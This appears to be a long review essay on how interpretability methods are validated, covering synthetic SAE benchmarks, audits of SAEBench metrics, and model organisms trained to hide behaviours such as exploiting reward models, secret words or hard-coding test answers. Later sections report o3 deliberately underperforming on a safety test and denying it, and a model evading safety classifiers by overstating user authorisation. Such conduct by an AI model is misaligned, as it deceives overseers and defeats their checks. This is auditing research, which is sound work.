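InterpBench's networks each perform one task and have too few features for a useful test of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, leave out the network altogether and generate activations from a dictionary that they know:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, summed over i = 1 to 16,384.

Each dᵢ is the direction of one planted feature, cᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The activation a has 768 dimensions, so the 16,384 directions have to overlap. On average about 34 features are active at once, and the rest have coefficients of zero.

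Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the pattern of active features realistic. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. They arranged 10,880 features in 128 trees, much as "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if the one above it is, and features directly below the same parent can't be active together. The activations are built as sums of a few directions, which is the main assumption behind SAEs, but they may not resemble those of any real network.

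They trained several SAE designs with 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of features, because they think SAEs for language models are always too small as well. They matched each entry with its closest planted feature and measured how well the two were active at the same times using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the entry is active) with recall (how often the entry is active when the feature is present). The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. Ordinary probes that had labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not fully extract.

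The testbed also let Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare reconstruction with the recovery of features, which nobody can do directly on a language model. Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction error would have put the matching pursuit SAE first, but it was poor at recovering features. This design chooses its entries one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. When the planted directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse, apparently because it had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

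### Auditing the scores

Researchers often compare SAEs using SAEBench, a standard collection of proxy metrics. David Chanin audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which appeared in May 2026. Two of them are the automated interpretability score and RAVEL, a test of causal editing. The other four work as follows:

- **Sparse probing** selects the k dictionary entries that best indicate a concept, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a classifier on only those entries. The score is the classifier's accuracy. SAEBench has one version with 5 datasets and a newer one with 113.
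- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then sets to zero the N entries that matter most to one probe. The score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. The probe may use gender to recognise doctors. The test sets to zero the N entries most associated with gender, and the score is how much of the accuracy lost to the bias this restores.

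Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the standard deviation between runs is s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, two SAEs must differ by about 3.93s before we can be 95% confident that one really scores higher. Some of the results were:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation as % of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
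|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

Some of the most stable scores do not measure whether a dictionary's directions are right, so they can miss a serious fault. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each entry had another entry's direction, the sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because both depend only on when each entry is active. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

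### Scores that fall during training

Next, Chanin trained four SAEs of two different designs on a language model and scored them at 28 points during training. TPP fell over time for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more. SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting of N = 10. If these scores were right, training would have made the SAEs worse.

This test assumes that training an SAE for longer makes it better. Matching pursuit SAEs give some reason to doubt this, since a design can get better at reconstruction without finding more features. But scores on sparse probing, causal editing and automated interpretability all improved during training, so it is more likely that something is wrong with SCR and TPP.

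Researchers usually compare SAEs that are more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and calculated 34 scores, counting different settings of the same test separately. Only seven of the scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The scores also hardly agreed on how to rank the variants. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four SAEs that differed more.

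### Comparing the scores with planted features

Neither test shows whether a high score means that an SAE has found the right features. To test this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to train 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality by pairing its dictionary entries one-to-one with planted directions and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. Chanin then ranked the SAEs by this measure and by each score, and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where +1 means the two orders are the same and −1 means they are reversed.

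| Score | Few entries | More entries | Most entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features outside the dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing figures are for combinations of features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active". Chanin included these because a human concept like "the letter L" may correspond to two features in a network, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. The test was too easy on single features, where nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 at k = 16 although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

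The third row is a negative control. An SAE with 4,096 entries should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, so its score on rarer ones should not reflect its quality. TPP tracked quality better on the rare features than on the common ones, which suggests that TPP responds to some mixing of rare and common features.

SCR did worst. At N = 500, it tended to give better SAEs lower scores. Even at N = 10, where its scores correlated reasonably well with SAE quality, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin had built this dictionary from the planted directions and given it the exact activations. A comparable test isn't possible on a language model, because nobody has a perfect dictionary for one.

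The audit could not include automated interpretability or causal editing, because the planted features have no meaning in ordinary language. It therefore does not show whether the automated interpretability score tracks dictionary quality.

Even when every feature is known, people have to decide what makes a dictionary good. Chanin also ranked the SAEs by F1, which measures whether entries are active at the right times. At N = 500, TPP had a correlation of +0.60 with the match in directions but −0.49 with F1. Chanin generously counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure. A researcher who cared about only one measure would judge some scores differently.

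### Verdicts that depend on what was planted

Chanin then repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data. These are the correlations with the match in directions for SCR at N = 10 and for sparse probing on single features at k = 16:

| Synthetic data | SCR | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Strength of features varies more | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features active half as often | +0.30 | 0.00 |
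| Features active 1.5 times as often | −0.10 | +1.00 |

SCR would seem an excellent score to someone who had planted the second kind of data and useless to someone who had planted the fourth, even though both would know the correct answer for every feature in their data. Choosing between these verdicts requires knowing which data are more like a language model's activations, which depends on how many features a real model has, how often they are active, and how strongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how to set these values because the true features of language models are unknown.

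Some of the range may be due to chance, since each variant had only five trained SAEs and one random set of tasks. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* counts the range against SCR, but sparse probing ranged from 0.00 to +1.00 on the same data. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between quality and sparsity in that variant. That may be right, but SCR's range should be checked for similar explanations. The stronger evidence against SCR is its result at N = 500 and how it scores the perfect dictionary.

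The argument that the synthetic data are realistic is also partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support it by noting that their testbed reproduces results from language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs do poorly despite good reconstruction. Chanin then used the synthetic data to judge SAEBench. If SAEBench's scores are unreliable, their agreement with the synthetic data is weaker evidence that the data are realistic. The argument is not fully circular, because the tests of noise and training used a real language model, and some of the reproduced results concern probing, which did comparatively well in the audit.

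### A benchmark that agrees with another benchmark

Researchers sometimes validate a new score by showing that it agrees with an existing one. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) measures how interpretable SAEs are without asking a language model to judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, for example, one story describes a very powerful computer and the other a device that can't compute anything. The score is the largest difference in any dictionary entry's activity between the two stories, plus the largest departure of any entry from its usual activity, minus a penalty based on the SAE's sparsity.

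Across 48 SAEs, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's "interpretability scores", which Gulko and colleagues call "ground truth". They don't list which SAEBench metrics these are, but judging by their introduction, they mean the automated interpretability score. They don't mention SCR or TPP, so the audit's worst findings do not apply to CE-Bench.

But the automated interpretability score is not a ground truth either. Chanin could not test it against planted features, and Heap and colleagues found that it can be nearly as high for random networks as for trained ones. A new score that agreed with it perfectly would share these weaknesses. Gulko and colleagues also chose the weight of the sparsity penalty to maximise the agreement between the two scores. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.55. Tuning one number is a small adjustment, but it makes the agreement weaker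 as independent evidence for the new score. They recommend their score as a filter that takes little compute, for use during development alongside other metrics, which seems reasonable.

### Scoring explanations without reading them

A test with correct answers can still fail to measure the intended skill if the way it was built gives the answers away. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) reported this problem in data used for automated interpretability scores. In one common version of the test, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit an entry's description.

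Chen examined stored results for 500 GPT-2 SAE features from Neuronpedia, a website that collects such features. For passages that activate a feature, the pipeline had extracted 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. Passages that do not activate the feature almost never had a mark on that token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the description or the text, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

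The stored results do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. Another rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and this score does not depend on their positions in those passages.

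The language models did not necessarily use the shortcut. In the 16 cases per model where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it, though this is a small sample. Chen also did not find that the shortcut had changed the ranking of features. When a different model scored the features on the stored passages and on passages cut at random positions, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The average score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but the passages also differed in length and composition.

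On the randomly cut passages, that model scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions do contain information about the features. Chen recommends publishing, beside every score, the best score a rule can get without reading the description, which is a negative control for the metric itself. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so these two rules cannot be used there, and the finding does not undermine its scores or those of CE-Bench in this way.

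### What failure on an easy case tells us

Developers of testbeds usually admit that their systems are simpler than real networks but argue that a method's failure on them is still informative. Gupta and colleagues say that methods that cannot find the circuits in InterpBench will not find circuits in large language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the same about SAEs that fail when features really are directions. They all agree that passing such a test would not show that a method works on a real model.

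Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, apply this reasoning to methods that divide a prediction among a model's inputs. They tested five of these methods on models that add up separate terms, so each term's value is its correct contribution. On 2,000 synthetic formulas, every method's errors grew as the formulas had more inputs and as more of the terms combined several inputs. Ordinary neural networks combine inputs in more complicated ways, so Carmichael and Scheirer would not expect a method that does badly on these models to do well on ordinary networks.

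This reasoning assumes that a method which works on real networks would also work on the testbed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of methods work on real networks, and that 90% of those pass the test, as do 50% of the others. A method that fails then has only an 8% chance of working on real networks. A pass raises the chance from 30% to 44%, so it is also evidence, but weaker. If a peculiarity of the testbed lets only 60% of the methods that work on real networks pass, a failure lowers the chance only to 26%, and either result is very weak evidence.

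Small gradients may be one such peculiarity in InterpBench. Carmichael and Scheirer found a clearer case when they tested the methods on generalised additive models, which add up smooth curves, and on neural networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks. LIME, a popular method, did much worse on the generalised additive models. On data about criminal defendants, its error was 0.781 for the generalised additive model and 0.062 for the neural network, where 0 means a perfect match in direction. It showed the same pattern on two other datasets. Someone who tested LIME only on the generalised additive models, which look simpler, would have underestimated its accuracy on the neural networks.

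The argument is stronger for SynthSAEBench, because its data satisfy the assumption SAEs depend on, that features are directions. If an SAE fails to recover features there, a violation of that assumption can't be the reason. But the data could still be harder than a real model's in other respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's feature directions overlap about as much as those of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, would if it had a billion features. If Gemma-2-2B has far fewer, its features overlap less and may be easier to find. The failure shows that current SAEs have a problem even when their main assumption holds, but not how serious the problem is in a language model.

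### Certainty against realism

Supporters of testbeds hope that if a network is built with known features or circuits, the only remaining doubt about a method tested on it will be whether the network is realistic enough. Researchers could then improve methods by raising their scores on testbeds, as language model developers do with benchmarks for coding or mathematics.

It is hard to build a network that is realistic and whose algorithm is known for certain. If researchers train a network in the ordinary way, they can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected. Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour have this problem, since researchers know the behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. Researchers can instead force a network to use a particular algorithm, as with Tracr and InterpBench, but then the algorithm or the training may be unlike anything in a real model.

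We should therefore trust a high score on a testbed less than a high score on a coding benchmark. People want coding problems solved, but nobody needed to understand the networks in InterpBench. Still, reducing the doubts to a question about realism is progress, because people can investigate realism piece by piece. That question is whether the similarity premise holds, and Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. One of their networks had a weight distribution much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than a compiled network did.

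Their other evidence is less independent because it uses ACDC, one of the methods under test, to argue that the test is fair. They ran ACDC on all three kinds of network, removed the components it rejected, and found that the accuracy of their networks changed more like that of ordinary ones. This argument does not require ACDC to be correct, but a network could appear realistic when tested with ACDC and still be unusual in a way that affects gradient-based methods, as the small gradients suggest.

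Researchers can also plant features in many different ways and put more trust in results that hold across all of them than in results from a single synthetic dataset. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the trees, and the frequency and strength of features, Matryoshka SAEs generally remained the best at recovering features and matching pursuit SAEs the best at reconstruction. The notable exception was that the oldest design matched the planted directions best when the strength of features varied a lot. Every variant still built activations out of fixed directions, however, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to plant.

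## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

Researchers plant features and circuits mostly in small networks or synthetic data. In a full-sized language model, they plant a behaviour instead. They fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data) until it reliably does something unusual, and they often train it to deny doing so. They call the result a model organism, a term from biology. To test an interpretability method, they give the method's output to an investigator who doesn't know what the planted behaviour is and see whether the investigator can identify it.

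People who build a model organism know less about it than people who compile a circuit into a network. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer first-person questions in ways that suited a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. On questions where the right answer depended on gender, the trained model did about as well as the original model did when told the user's gender. So they know that the model treats the user as a woman, but not whether it has one internal representation of "this user is female" or many separate adjustments to its answers about health, lifestyle and so on. They argue that a model must represent its secret internally to use it, which is plausible but leaves open what form the representation takes.

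A model organism therefore tests whether a method detects something, and only indirectly whether the method explains it correctly. If a method returns "female" for this model but not for the original one, it has detected an effect of the fine-tuning. An investigator could reach the right answer this way even if the method misdescribed how the model uses the information. If the method returns nothing, either it missed the representation or the model has no representation of the kind the method is designed to detect.

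Cywiński and colleagues note that their procedure would work for almost any attribute of the user, such as age or occupation. Someone could use it to train a model to treat the user as a novice. Running an expertise probe on that model would show whether the probe responds to this treatment, but not whether the model uses the probe's direction to produce it.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model with a range of tools, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were one of the techniques, and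 that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active.

Like LIGO's blind injections, the game tested people and instruments together against an answer that everyone accepted. But it had only four teams and one model, and the teams had several tools, so it reveals little about how much any one tool contributed. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer. Later researchers replaced the human teams with language models that use the tools on their own, which makes it possible to repeat the game many times with different tools.

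### Secret words

A single-word secret is easier to score. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play the game Taboo. Each gives hints about its own secret word but never says it, even when the player guesses correctly. The word does not appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was trained to give.

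The researchers tried to recover each word in ten attempts. These are the rates at which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Asking with deliberately tricky prompts | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret word is", after three turns of play | 70% |
| Letting another language model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% |
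| SAE, top entry | 35% |
| SAE, top five entries | 55% |

The interpretability methods found something real, but reading the hints worked better. The researchers play this down because a model with a concealed objective would not produce hints about it. They also applied both methods at layer 32 because they had seen that the secret word often appeared there. They could see this only because they knew the words, and someone looking for an unknown secret would have to choose a layer without that knowledge.

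By October 2025 they had three kinds of secret-keeping model: new Taboo models, models that know the user's gender, and a model that follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A small language model acted as the auditor, and in most settings it guessed the secret better when it received the output of the logit lens or an SAE. The same kind of output from the original models, before fine-tuning, did not help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This well-chosen negative control shows that the auditor was not simply picking likely answers from any plausible list of words.

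Again, a simpler technique did better. Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time for gender and for the encoded instruction. The interpretability methods did worse on prompts that asked for the secret directly. The researchers suggest this is because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not be present in its activations then.

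### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers change the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder to

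h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is an activation from the model under study. This rescales v to the same length as h and adds it. They then fine-tune the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some ask about instructions that the model received ("What is the assistant's tone?"), some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest ask for the words just before or after the activations.

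Training an oracle is thus a kind of calibration, but the most important uses fall outside the calibrated range. The answers in training are in or near the text that the other model was reading, whereas an auditor is looking for something that fine-tuning put into the weights. Karvonen and colleagues never trained their oracles on fine-tuned models, yet the oracles recovered the secret word in 21% of attempts on Taboo models, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On the encoded instruction, they scored 59%, compared with 52%.

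*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and use that text to answer. Like a probe, it could then identify a novice from the wording of the prompt, even if the model being studied had not inferred this. Model organisms help with this problem. Karvonen and colleagues used prompts and replies that did not give away the secret word, so an oracle could not have found it just by reconstructing the text.

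### AuditBench

AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 model organisms made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, some using only examples of replies that reveal nothing and others using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions.

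The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts and then collected the replies, without using activations. The most successful of these tools reached 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped in one of the four kinds of model, those trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the average success rate by between three and four percentage points.

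Interpretability tools helped the agent investigate a model trained to criticise AI regulation, but two tools that only collected the model's replies helped at least as much. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either of the two tools that collected replies.

These scores depend on both the method and the investigator using it. Another model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE returned an entry about the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles. A different investigator might have done better with the same output.

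Knowing the hidden behaviour also lets researchers identify false leads. When agents used a tool that pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, their success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agents pursued. On an ordinary model, an investigator might have reported these confessions as discoveries. But the answer key in AuditBench is incomplete, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. An agent that correctly reported one of those quirks would have been marked wrong.

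### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some model organisms are easy to interpret for reasons that may not apply to ordinary models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 of them, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and others gave dangerous advice, loved cats or played Taboo. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

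δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original),

using activations from the middle layer.

If the fine-tuning affected only relevant prompts, this difference should contain little information about it. But when they translated δ into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the planted subject, depending on the model. When they added a multiple of δ to the activations, the cat-loving model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about a cosy cat café.

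An agent based on GPT-5 that was given these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. Agents without the results identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions to the models. The figures for recovering specific details were 30% with the results and 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse for all three models they tested, but improved predictions on unrelated text for two of them, as one would expect if the constant signal were a harmful side effect on such text.

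The same analysis showed little or no trace in models with broad chat training. This suggests that the traces come from narrow fine-tuning, and that a method's success on these model organisms may depend on an artefact that ordinary training doesn't leave.

The secret-word models probably had the same fault. In a footnote, Cywiński and colleagues say that an earlier version of their Taboo models made the interpretability methods "unrealistically effective". For the later version, they mixed ten unrelated conversations into the training data for each relevant one. In May, the logit lens had found more than half of the words when allowed five guesses per attempt, but on the later models the best of the older interpretability methods reached only 4%. The prompts and the scoring had also changed, so the extra data account for an unknown share of this fall.

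### The model organism lottery

If a behaviour can be easy to find because of how it was planted, a fair test should keep the behaviour the same and vary how it is planted. In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues did this by training 61 model organisms from two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours. Some treat eight false facts about baking cakes as true, some favour Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and some mention submarines in any military context.

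Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model. The training data are conversations that show the behaviour, documents that mention it indirectly, or, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the behaviour. Each type of data has one version with only relevant examples and one that adds an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh method is closer to how companies train models. Szablewski and colleagues took the original data from the stage where OLMo learned from preferred answers, changed part of it to favour the planted behaviour, and reran the whole stage. They call this integrated training, and it was possible because OLMo's developers have published all their training data.

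A model that mentions submarines more often might be easier to interpret for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the amount of training until all the versions showed a behaviour about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all ended up within six percentage points of the integrated version. On irrelevant prompts, the models showed the behaviour 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also had a language model guess the behaviour from ordinary replies alone. It did moderately well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models and the matching Gemma models out of the main results.

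The researchers tested activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, and steering, which adds the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations while the model writes. They left out SAEs, which gave too little signal. For oracles and steering, a language model that did not know the behaviour read the output and proposed a hypothesis, and a second model that knew the behaviour graded the hypothesis. As a negative control, the researchers also graded the output for each behaviour against the other two behaviours, to see how high a score could be by chance.

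They then made 96 further models by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher). A student started as a clean model of the other base type and trained on conversations that its teacher had produced. The researchers matched its behaviour to the teacher's in the same way. These are the average rates at which activation oracles led to the right behaviour:

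| Model organisms | Behaviour recovered |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated | 10.8% |
| Students of directly trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students whose teachers learned from conversations | 28.9% |
| Students whose teachers learned from documents | 21.7% |
| Students whose teachers learned from DPO | 5.6% |

Students scored lower on average than directly trained models for every behaviour and both base models. The other three methods showed similar trends on the students that the researchers tested. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and steering in every group. The other training methods had no stable ranking, because the method that produced the most readable Italian-food models did not reliably produce the most readable submarine models, and changing the base model sometimes changed the order.

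When Szablewski and colleagues replaced the submarine data with synthetic data and matched the behaviour again, the models generally became harder to interpret. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but they tested this only on the cake models, which were already hard to interpret, so the scores had less room to vary.

The study's main weakness is its scale. The models have about a billion parameters, and the behaviours are harmless habits that nobody trained the models to conceal. Models that show a behaviour equally often may also differ in other ways. I wouldn't expect either weakness to explain the gap between 41.1% and 16.3%. The results show that a method can find a behaviour easily in one model and hardly at all in another that shares it.

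### Does unrelated data make the test harder?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In their experiments, one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts their agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, but in eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, the unrelated data clearly lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

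Part of the disagreement may come from what each team held constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant examples fixed, while Szablewski and colleagues matched how strongly their models showed the behaviour. When Minder and colleagues added other data, the planted false facts became noticeably weaker in one of their three models, so some of the fall in readability could reflect a weaker behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because their other two models lost much less of the planted facts and still became harder to read.

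The teams also relied on different methods. Minder and colleagues used steering and translation into words. Szablewski and colleagues' usable logit lens results tended towards lower scores with mixing, but their steering results were too sparse to show a trend. So mixing may well remove the constant signal that Minder and colleagues found, while leaving other information that an oracle can use. A developer who adds unrelated data can't assume that this makes the test realistic, or even harder.

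### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Researchers test methods on model organisms because they want to find behaviours that nobody planted. As in the calibration of gravitational-wave detectors, extending the results to such behaviours depends on the similarity premise, which here is that models store natural and planted behaviours in the same way in every respect that affects the method. To establish this directly, researchers would need to know how models store natural behaviours, which is what they want the methods to reveal.

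As with the voltmeter, a general doubt would count for little, but researchers have found specific differences that matter. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant signal that broad chat training doesn't, and distilling the behaviour into a student model greatly lowers an oracle's success without changing how often the behaviour appears. We don't yet know whether natural behaviours are more like those of the directly trained models or those of the students, and the meaning of an audit depends on which they resemble.

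Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and suppose the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such behaviours 41.1% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.1 × 0.589 / (0.1 × 0.589 + 0.9), or about 6.1%. If it finds them only 5.6% of the time, as with the students of DPO teachers, a clean result lowers the chance only to 9.5%.

### Planting in many different ways

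Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their constructions is most like a future model, so they recommend testing on many, as do Szablewski and colleagues. If a method succeeded on all of them, its success could not depend on a peculiarity of one. This would weaken the premise, because a natural behaviour would no longer have to resemble any particular model organism, but only have no new property that defeats the method.

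The model organisms could still share a property that natural behaviours lack, just as the fluids that physicists use to imitate black holes might share one that black holes lack. For every model organism, somebody chose one behaviour and wrote or selected data to produce it. But for now this reply fails for a simpler reason, because the methods do not succeed on all the constructions. Their scores vary widely, which shows that the construction matters but not which score to expect on an ordinary model.

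### Imitating ordinary training

Integrated training supports the similarity premise in another way. If a planted behaviour and a natural one arise from the same kind of training, the model probably stores them in similar ways. The premise then rests on a similarity between training processes rather than between network internals. I think this is an improvement, because people can compare training processes without an interpretability method, by reading the data and seeing which stage produced the behaviour.

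The comparison is far from complete. Integrated training changes one late stage of a small model's training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned in earlier stages to be harder to find. They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers.

It is also unclear how broad ordinary training is. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn that narrow fine-tuning can make a planted concept too prominent and leave the rest of a model's behaviour unconstrained. But they add that companies' later training is probably much narrower than the initial training on internet text, and suggest that a real tendency to scheme might be prominent even when irrelevant. If so, some readable traces could be realistic, and removing them would make the test too hard.

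For this reason, a low score on a test model is not evidence that the model is realistic. Students of DPO teachers were about as hard to interpret as models with integrated training, but this doesn't show that a company's model would store a behaviour the way a student does. Students are hard and cheap test cases, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend them as such. But if developers treated the models their methods fail on as the realistic ones, they would be assuming how well those methods work on natural behaviours.

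Researchers could better support the premise by finding out why the constructions differ. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that people's fine-tuning data have an unnatural style, which leaves a signature that student models don't inherit because they learn from a teacher model's normal replies. Researchers could test this by rewriting the data in the model's own style and training again. If the suggestion is right, they would know one way in which a natural behaviour must resemble a planted one, and could check for it in real training data. Cloud and Slocum think that results can carry over to other kinds of training when people understand a phenomenon well enough.

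### Behaviours that nobody planted

Instead of planting a behaviour, researchers can test methods on natural behaviours that they have confirmed by other means. Cywiński and colleagues mention a documented case in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and denied it when asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Researchers could mix such cases with similar innocent ones and ask an investigator to tell them apart using only the model's activations.

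In this test, the way the model stores the behaviour is natural by definition, so the original similarity premise is no longer needed. The test relies instead on the premise that behaviours other checks miss resemble those they catch. This seems reasonable for a behaviour that is missed only because it is rare. It is much less safe for a behaviour that the model conceals, since whatever hides it from other checks might also make it harder to read in the activations. In natural cases, as in planted ones, a transcript can also confirm what a model did without confirming the internal process that led to it.

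This reply seems the most useful of the three for claims about behaviours that sometimes show openly. Researchers still need model organisms to study well-concealed behaviours, because they have few confirmed natural cases to test on.

### Interpretability in developers' safety assessments

Developers already use these methods to assess their own models. Anthropic tried activation oracles, SAE features and other methods as practical tools in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. By June, it was drawing a conclusion about what a model represents. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

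This claim is about the model's awareness of wrongdoing during a behaviour that was already visible, so success at finding hidden behaviours would not be enough to validate it. A closer test would use two model organisms that take the same action, one trained in a setting where the action is forbidden and the other in a setting where it is allowed. A reliable method should indicate awareness of wrongdoing only in the first. The researchers would also have to ask both models about the rules, to check that the training had produced the intended difference.

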